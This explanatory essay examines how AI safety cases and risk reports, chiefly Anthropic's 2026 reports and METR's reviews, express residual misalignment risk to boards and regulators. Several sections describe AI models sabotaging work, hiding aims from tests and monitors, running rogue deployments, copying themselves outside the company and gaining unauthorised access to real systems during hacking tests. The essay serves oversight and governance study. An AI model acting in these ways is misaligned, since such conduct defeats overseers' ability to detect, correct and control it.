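# How safety cases should express residual risk to decision makers without technical training

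## What is a safety case, and who has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable?

A safety case sets out step by step, with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. British offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after a fire at King's Cross and a train crash at Clapham, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and the accompanying change in regulation. Regulators used to write detailed rules and check that companies followed them. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the company has to show that its system meets it.

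In the last few years, researchers and developers have begun to adapt safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Other industries have long used safety cases, but Habli and colleagues acknowledge that these industries adopted the method because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works, and that it can become a paperwork exercise. A review highlighted this danger after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

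Even with a good safety case, some risk remains after all safeguards are in place. This is called residual risk, and someone has to accept or refuse it. For frontier AI, that person may be a board member, executive, regulator or legislator, and often cannot check the technical argument.

### A small example

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. The worry is misalignment: a model pursuing aims, or acting in ways, that its developers did not intend and would object to. A much shortened safety case, with invented figures, might look like this:

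- Top claim: over the next six months, the agent will not seriously damage the company's systems by acting against its developers' intentions.
  - Sub-claim 1: the agent very rarely attempts anything harmful. Evidence: testers gave it 2,000 realistic tasks with opportunities for sabotage, and it took none of them.
  - Sub-claim 2: if the agent does attempt something harmful, staff will stop it in time. Evidence: staff planted 50 harmful actions among its ordinary work, and the monitor flagged 45 before they took effect.

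The evidence for the first sub-claim comes from an alignment assessment, which tests how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The evidence for the second concerns monitoring, in which people, or more often other AI models, check what the agent does and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these pieces. For example, damage requires both an attempt and a failure to stop it, so if attempts are rare and staff stop most of them, damage should be very rare. Writers of safety cases sometimes leave the argument out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published framework for AI in which a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on test evidence, with no explanation of why the tests are enough.

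Some doubt remains, partly because the monitor missed five of the 50 planted actions. An agent that sabotaged one task in a thousand would also have about a one in seven chance of showing no sabotage in 2,000 tests. The agent might recognise that it is being tested and behave better, and a capable model might choose subtler sabotage than the staff planted. Worse, the two sub-claims may fail together, because an agent that can hide its aims from testers may also be good at getting past a monitor. Multiplying the two failure rates would then make the system look safer than it is.

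Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Scope means the conditions under which the argument holds. The example covers six months of use by the company's own engineers, so the company would need a new case if it sold the agent to hospitals. Buhl, Sett and colleagues also start from the assumption that reviewers should treat a system as unsafe until the developer gives convincing arguments that it is safe.

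Real safety cases have the same structure but many more parts. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight main claims, and some of those rest on sub-claims. (A risk report is a developer's periodic document stating how much catastrophic risk its models pose and why it believes so.) In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so nobody can write "full and correct safety cases". They list how to put a number on confidence in an argument among the unsolved problems.

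### Residual risk and its owner

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety engineers try to remove a hazard and, where they cannot, make the harm less likely or less severe. Feakins and colleagues give an example from AI. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research presented a training method that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains after training may become residual risk for the developer to accept.

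In established safety practice, the developer documents everything it did to reduce the risk, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The decision takes more than technical knowledge. An engineer can estimate how often a monitor will miss an attack, but that estimate does not settle how many misses are tolerable, for what benefit, or who should bear the harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, separates these two questions. The company's risk reports must analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", and must also explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why.

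In the policy, Anthropic also says it is most worried about misalignment in AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, it expects these to be mainly models widely used inside AI companies. Such models could influence how developers train their successors and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether the models are safe.

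### Likelihood, severity and confidence

A statement such as "the risk is low" can mean at least three things: that the harm is unlikely, that it would be mild if it happened, or that the authors feel sure of their argument. A decision maker needs to know each of these separately.

Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs in a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk, in the standard engineering definition that Feakins and colleagues use, combines the two. For example, in the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more per year (the likelihood) of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people (the severity).

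Many risk assessments multiply likelihood by severity, which works poorly for the most extreme harms. If one treats the severity of the end of humanity as unlimited, any chance of it above zero gives an unlimited risk, and no developer could ever release anything. Feakins and colleagues raise this difficulty and turn to a British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop reducing risk when the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This makes a decision possible, but someone still has to judge what is disproportionate when the possible loss is so large.

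Confidence in a safety case is how sure someone is that its argument is right, which is different from how likely the harm is. Two reports might both estimate the yearly chance of an accident at one in a thousand, one from decades of records and the other from a week of discussion among five engineers. A board has far better reason to rely on the first estimate.

When a reported probability is very small, confidence in the safety case can matter more than the figure itself. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at one in a million, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that the argument behind this figure is mistaken. Suppose also that, if it is mistaken, the true chance is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. That is 500 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

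This problem is worse for AI than for a bridge or a reactor, because a misaligned AI system may behave differently when it is being inspected. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate much of AI research, developers carefully examine whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. In Buhl and colleagues' approach, the developer states the objective, with its likelihood and severity, and separately explains how confident it is that each claim is true. Calculating that confidence is harder, and a later section covers it.

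### Who decides, and what reaches them

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages. The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the reviewed case goes to the people who decide. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. For frontier AI, people inside the company make most of these decisions.

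Anthropic's policy lays out the process in unusual detail. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its specialists assess the risks and draft the report, then collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

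After two executives make the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it with the report and the internal feedback. The trust is an independent body whose members hold no equity in the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve a report in only one situation, when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the company's own systems add relatively little to dangers that other developers' systems pose anyway.

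The trustees are distinguished people, mostly known for work in other fields. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Both are skilled with numbers, but that does not enable them to judge whether a particular test of a model's hidden aims is any good, so they depend on other people's judgement for that.

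Outside reviewers could supply it. Under the policy, Anthropic must commission a full external review when the report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and has a public version that omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The trust can also request a review, and must approve the choice of reviewer. But reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the board has read the report, and will in any case arrive after the executives have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished first.

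Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. More than two months later, on 20 October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR also ran a broader pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covering misalignment risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. However, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judges in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that risk reports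 are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 (2025) applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

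New York's version is nearly identical. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must send their summaries of internal risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and report incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

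Both statutes use numbers to define how severe a catastrophic risk must be. It must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For likelihood, they require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Their reporting provisions don't prescribe how a developer must express likelihood, so one company may write "low", another may write "one in a thousand", and a third may describe its tests without giving an estimate. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This prohibition is probably easier to enforce against a wrong number than against a vague word like "low".

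Illinois SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which may improve how assessments are checked. The European Union comes closer to requiring developers to estimate the likelihood of harm. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm. They can present these estimates as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers.

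The person accountable for accepting the risk usually works from a summary. State officials in California and New York receive summaries because the statutes require no more, and state legislators, who are further removed, receive yearly reports of anonymised incidents. Anthropic's directors and trustees get the whole report, but the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and its summary of findings takes up about four of them. A director who cannot follow the technical argument has to rely on those four pages and on the people who wrote them. If the summary fails to distinguish likelihood from confidence, or omits a condition on which the argument depends, the director may accept a risk quite different from the one the specialists had in mind.

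## What do AI developers now tell boards and regulators about misalignment risk?

Anthropic has rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models at least four times since October 2025, each time in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. For Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began writing, they found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. They said they knew of no other frontier developer that had published a full case of this kind.

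The document is called a risk report rather than a safety case because it describes the existing level of risk and doesn't argue that the company has met a level set in advance. If a developer argues that a risk is below a stated limit, a director can ask whether the argument succeeds. If the developer only describes the risk as "very low", the director must also decide whether that is low enough.

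In February 2026, Anthropic gave almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible", for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. In April, it assessed Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that could find severe software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to "low" in its August report, which covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2.

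### What the ratings leave open

None of these ratings comes with a probability or a time period. METR's 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's explanation that "very low but not negligible" means the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes, but "significant" is also vague. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, finds no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and so calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

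Anthropic came closest to giving a number in February, when it described the size of the harm. It was most concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by 50% or more relative to what it would otherwise be. This is a relative risk, which compares one risk with another without giving the size of either. A 50% increase would raise a 10% chance of catastrophe to 15%, but would raise a 1 in 10,000 chance to only 1.5 in 10,000.

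So a board would need three numbers to work out what "very low" means here: the chance of the sabotage, the existing chance of a catastrophe, and how much the sabotage would add to it. Suppose, for illustration, that the sabotage has a 2% chance of happening and would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. It then adds 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000, to the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic gave only an example of the increase when it described the threat.

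The executive summary of the February report uses "low" in two ways. In a table, Anthropic rated three of its four catastrophic risks "very low", two of them with the words "but not negligible", and the fourth "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below the table, it used "low" to cover both ratings when it wrote that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models" and concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. Six months later, news outlets reported on a change from one rating to the other.

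A reader also can't tell from the summary whose risk each rating describes. Anthropic said it would consider both the risk its own systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These could differ greatly, but the summary table has only one rating for each threat.

The ratings are also hard to compare over time, because the range of behaviour they cover has changed. In February, Anthropic included harm from "more innocent mistakes" that a model makes when the stakes are high. According to thezvi, the August version covers only misaligned behaviour and leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Between the two versions, the rating rose, its scope narrowed, and the models became more capable.

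### How Anthropic argued for "low" in August 2026

In the August report, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards fail to prevent. Expected harm is an average that weights each possible harm by its chance of happening. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million, for example, is an expected loss of $10,000.

The company then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is any form that staff already have reason to think exists, such as a model cheating on a task to get a better score. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across many situations, so staff would expect to see signs of it in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow conditions that tests could miss. For example, a model might generally behave well but sabotage any work on its own successor.

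For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three factors: the chance that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then adds the results. The August report's main claims rate these factors as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
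| Known | Yes, staff have seen examples | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | "Low" | "Likely" |

Anthropic reassures readers with a different argument in each row. It accepts that known misalignment exists but argues that it does little harm. For pervasive misalignment, it argues mainly that there isn't any, because such widespread misbehavior would probably have been noticed. It is less confident in its rating for context-dependent misalignment, which is harder to find by testing.

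Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on their behaviour. Staff who have seen no serious sabotage can take comfort from that only if a model couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic cites its models' poor results on tests of hidden reasoning and of disguising their actions. But thezvi points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and hide its abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that many of its other claims would then fail.

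Anthropic's argument that its safeguards would work has four steps. A model trying to cause serious harm would probably need several attempts. Some attempts would take place in activity that monitors cover, although monitors examine only a sample of some kinds of activity. Staff would then detect at least one attempt, and would act in time to prevent the most serious harm. This argument covers reversible harms inside the company. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

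These calculations all cover eight routes to catastrophe, including tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and undermining government decisions. Anthropic claims that this list is sufficient, but thezvi argues that addressing eight dangers a company has thought of is little evidence of how it would cope with an unexpected one.

### Can words be multiplied?

Breaking the risk into factors lets a critic accept most of the argument and dispute a single step, which would be impossible if Anthropic had published only the word "low". But the formula multiplies the factors, and they are given in words rather than numbers, so the product can't be calculated.

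Two directors could reasonably read the row for pervasive misalignment very differently. One might read "very unlikely" as 5% and "somewhat likely" to be prevented as 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that it isn't prevented. Multiplying 5% by 40% gives 2%, or one in 50. The other might read the same words as 0.1% and 80%, which gives one in 5,000, a hundredth of the first result. Neither director would know how much harm the misalignment would do, because that factor has no rating.

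The evidence behind "very unlikely" presents a similar difficulty. Anthropic supports that rating with four arguments, but each leads to a weaker conclusion. On two of them, it judges severe pervasive misalignment to be "unlikely", and on the other two "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger rating if each draws on separate evidence. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 50%, and two of the arguments, taken alone, would each lower it to 20%, while the other two would each lower it to 30%. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 1%.

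If the arguments share a weakness, though, they support one another much less. At the extreme, four arguments that restate the same evidence would leave the estimate at about 20%. Anthropic's four arguments concern its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, the training of its current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Several depend on the models being unable to hide what they are doing. A reader who sees only the words can't tell how much Anthropic allowed for that overlap.

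Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "very low", but it rates the risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, for example by planting a hidden instruction in training data, as "low". As thezvi points out, the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one part of it. The "very low" rating may cover only misalignment that arises naturally, since Anthropic's detailed analysis is limited to that, but few directors would notice the distinction in a 186-page report.

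Even if its staff disagree about a likelihood, Anthropic could publish the range of their estimates. A board would learn more from that range than from one word the staff can all accept. Anthropic could reply that numbers would give a false impression of precision. In the August report, it says of the separate risk of AI automating research that the probabilities are hard to assess and its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. Those are fair reasons not to publish a single figure, but they don't rule out a range.

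### One changed word

Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in August, although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company attributed the higher rating to "increased uncertainty" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during tests of hacking skill. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth case among them. It then searched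 about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

These incidents did not cause a catastrophe of the kind the rating covers. They matter to the rating because much of the argument assumes that staff would notice serious misbehaviour, and nobody noticed these cases for months. According to thezvi, Anthropic found them only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a risk rating. As the earlier example of a one-in-a-million estimate showed, a modest chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself. But a director who sees only that the rating went from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether sabotage has become more likely or the specialists trust their own argument less. A board might respond to the first by restricting where the company uses its models, and to the second by paying for better tests or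 an outside review.

Professional readers interpreted the change differently. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presented it in the headline as a rise in risk, though the article mentioned the cybersecurity incidents. A personal blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), described the rating as having moved up "in severity" rather than in likelihood. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) placed misalignment among "smaller hazards", in contrast with catastrophic ones such as biological weapons, but Anthropic was rating a catastrophic risk in both cases. Three articles are not an experiment, but all were written by people who follow technology, for readers who do too.

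In its April report, Anthropic wrote that the risk had risen but kept the label "very low". In August, it changed the label even though it thought the old one was probably still justified. Someone who followed only the labels would have missed the increase reported in April and might have misunderstood the August change.

The August report also retroactively changed the February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had learned that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on 133 million chats by contractors, over about eleven months up to April 2026, according to The Next Web. The "very low" that readers saw in February therefore depended on a safeguard with a large gap. Elsewhere in the August report, the same change of wording reflected growing doubt about an argument rather than a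 discovered failure.

Regulators also receive lists of possible harms. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to tell the US Securities and Exchange Commission about anything that might harm investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that these risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. One is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This doesn't contradict a rating of "low", because a harm can be both possible and unlikely. But investors who read only that passage don't learn how likely Anthropic thinks the harm is, and the risk report's summary gives that likelihood in only one word.

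### What outside reviewers made of it

In METR's October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

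A newspaper could fairly report this review as "outside experts agree that risk is low" or as "outside experts find risk report inadequate". Both can be true, because the risk of harm can be low even if the report's argument for that conclusion is weak.

A board that knows the reason for the low rating can better judge how long it is likely to last. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it may stay low when a somewhat better model arrives, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm, the rating becomes less reassuring with every improvement, and developers are working hard to make improvements. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its August analysis. In a summary for the board, "low, mainly because current models lack the skill" would therefore be much more useful than "low".

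The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That section covers the danger that AI systems speed up research, including AI research, faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. A board needs to hear both findings, because the present danger may be low even when a warning about future danger is already due.

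METR had been harsher about the equivalent section of the February report. In a May review, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". Rejecting an argument does not show that its conclusion is false, but it still matters to someone who must decide whether to rely on that conclusion, because the rating then rests on the developer's judgement.

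METR's *Frontier Risk Report* studied the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without the developer's knowledge or control, at the four participating companies. According to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the report's main finding was that agents in use in February and March 2026 plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust.

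This wording is still vague in places, since "plausibly" is not a probability and a reader might ask what would count as "highly robust". But it specifies an event, which systems could cause it and when, and it distinguishes a small version from one that would be hard to stop. This gives a director without technical training much more to ask about than the word "low" does, such as how the company would find a small rogue deployment, how long that would take, and what must change before agents could build a robust one.

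The finding also has limits that would be lost in a short quotation. According to URIBurner, METR left out indirect ways AI systems might undermine human control. The summary also gives a rate above 80% for monitors catching bad behaviour, but that rate comes from artificial scenarios and could be quite different for a real sabotage attempt.

### Evidence or verdicts?

All of these documents end in a verdict, and some people in the field think that verdicts are getting too much attention. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A company may report good results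 on an alignment test when it has only trained the model to do well on that test.

Cotra took part in a METR investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, though she writes in a personal capacity. She wants companies and outside investigators to concentrate on producing and publishing concrete evidence. This would let competitors copy methods that work, bring in scientists with no financial interest in faster progress, and expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company they are examining. If an evaluator publishes only a judgement that the risk is low, outsiders have no good way to judge the quality of the investigation.

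Publishing more test results seems to be little help to a director or legislator, who can't assess the evidence but still has to decide whether to approve a model. Companies will also have to withhold some details that could help attackers or competitors, as Cotra accepts.

Her argument is stronger as a reason to trust or distrust the verdict. Most patients can't check a clinical trial, but they benefit when doctors with no stake in the drug can. Similarly, a director who can't judge a test for hidden aims can ask several outside specialists whether they would reach the same conclusion, provided they have seen the evidence. If they haven't, the director can only ask whether they trust Anthropic. Even when the evidence is published, the verdict must be clear, because the director still has to understand what the specialists are agreeing to. If three specialists endorse "low" but have different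 probabilities in mind, they agree less than they seem to.

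## How do people read words such as "unlikely" and "very low"?

In March 1951, a board of senior American intelligence officials told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the rest of the board the same question. One member had meant about 20%, another had meant 80%, and the others fell in between.

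Kent's colleagues had all worked on the intelligence estimate and agreed to its wording, but they understood it differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent wrote that this shook him perhaps more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. He and a colleague made a table that assigned odds to five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. Some colleagues welcomed the table and others laughed at it. A group that Kent called the "poets" objected that it gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on printing it in every estimate. A survey published alongside his article, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about most other expressions.

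### Three official scales

Several organisations have since adopted verbal likelihood scales like Kent's table. Such a scale is a fixed list of words, each with its own range of probabilities. The table below compares the scales used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science; by American intelligence analysts, under their standard, Directive 203; and by British intelligence analysts, who call theirs a yardstick. It leaves out the IPCC's few in-between phrases.

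| IPCC | US Directive 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
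| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Kent wanted to ban phrases like the British one. He thought writers should use "possible" only for events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never with a modifier.

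The top row matters most for residual risk because it holds the lowest probabilities. The lowest band runs up to 1% on the IPCC scale and up to 5% on the British one, so on either scale a risk of 1 in 100 gets the same label as a risk of 1 in 10,000. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 1 in 10,000, though an analyst who needed one would probably use "almost no chance".

If a company runs a 1 in 100 risk every year for ten years, the harm has almost a 10% chance of happening at least once. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance over ten years is about 1 in 1,000. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets an even lower limit of 1 in 10 million a year. A risk 100,000 times that limit could still count as "exceptionally unlikely" in a climate report.

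These scales work well enough for many climate forecasts and intelligence judgements, where the useful distinctions often lie between 5% and 95%. They are hard to extend to lower probabilities because ordinary language has few words for small chances. Laypeople who tried to describe ten probabilities relevant to ear, nose and throat surgery could not find enough words to tell them apart.

Anthropic uses the words "very low" and "low", which don't appear on any of the three scales. The scales describe how likely an event is, whereas "low risk" may also describe how bad the event would be.

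### Readers move extreme words towards the middle

A scale helps only if readers understand its words as the writers intend. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested this on more than 11,000 people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the probabilities they thought the IPCC meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and the pattern held across countries and languages.

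In an earlier experiment by Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), readers' average best estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely". The IPCC defines "unlikely" as at most 33% and "likely" as at least 66%. Readers therefore put only ten points between two words that should be at least 33 points apart.

This pull towards the middle is partly arithmetic. If an author means 3%, a reader who guesses too low can be wrong by at most three points, but a reader who guesses too high can be wrong by 50. A few high guesses can raise the average even if most readers come close.

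*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with Directive 203. The 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them Australian, who read statements from American intelligence reports. The pull towards the middle appeared only at the ends of the scale, where participants gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the directive does and "almost certainly" a lower one. They read "unlikely" as 29% on average when it appeared in a report and 22% when it stood alone, both in the lower half of the directive's 20–45% range.

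The two scales may explain some of the difference between the experiments. The IPCC's ranges overlap, unlike the American ones, so anything "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale is also "unlikely". Wintle and colleagues point out that few readers would expect this.

Wintle and colleagues also found that readers disagreed more about negative words than positive ones. The standard deviation of the best estimates, which measures their spread around the average, was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but only 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Residual-risk statements almost always use the negative words. They also tend to use the extreme ones, and readers in both experiments overestimated the small chances that extreme words describe.

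### "Low" on a scale of danger

The nearest evidence on the word "low" comes from avalanche forecasts, which grade danger in five steps from "low" to "very high". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), Ebert, Miller and colleagues asked 320 users of Scottish forecasts to imagine someone crossing a large, steep slope and to estimate, for each danger level, the chance that the person would set off an avalanche. The average estimates were 9% for "low", 24% for "moderate", 46% for "considerable", 66% for "high" and 84% for "very high".

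These estimates are far too high. Ebert and colleagues used accident records to estimate the real chance at very roughly 0.1% for each slope crossed, with all danger levels combined. Participants could answer only in whole percentages, so they could not give a figure that small. But the median answer for "low" was 5%, well above the smallest figure available.

Participants' answers also rose by roughly the same amount at each step, whereas avalanche scientists mean each step to multiply the chance. Published estimates of the multiplier range from about two to ten. Only about one participant in ten gave answers in which every increase was larger than the one before.

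When a rating changes from "very low" to "low", a director may assume the risk has risen only slightly. If the developer's scale works like the avalanche scale, the risk may have risen tenfold. Anthropic has not said how far apart its ratings are, so its directors can't correct for this error even if they know about it.

### A worse outcome makes the same word sound more likely

People also interpret a likelihood word differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 review of how people and language models express doubt, cites three studies in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe (Weber and Hilton, 1990; Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006; Harris and Corner, 2011). The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how common the event is (its base rate).

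Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed that people sometimes interpret a word such as "possible" as a tactful way to soften bad news. A patient whose doctor mentions a "possible" grave illness may therefore assume that the illness is more likely than the word suggests. A director might read a developer's report the same way, particularly since the developer has a commercial reason to soften it.

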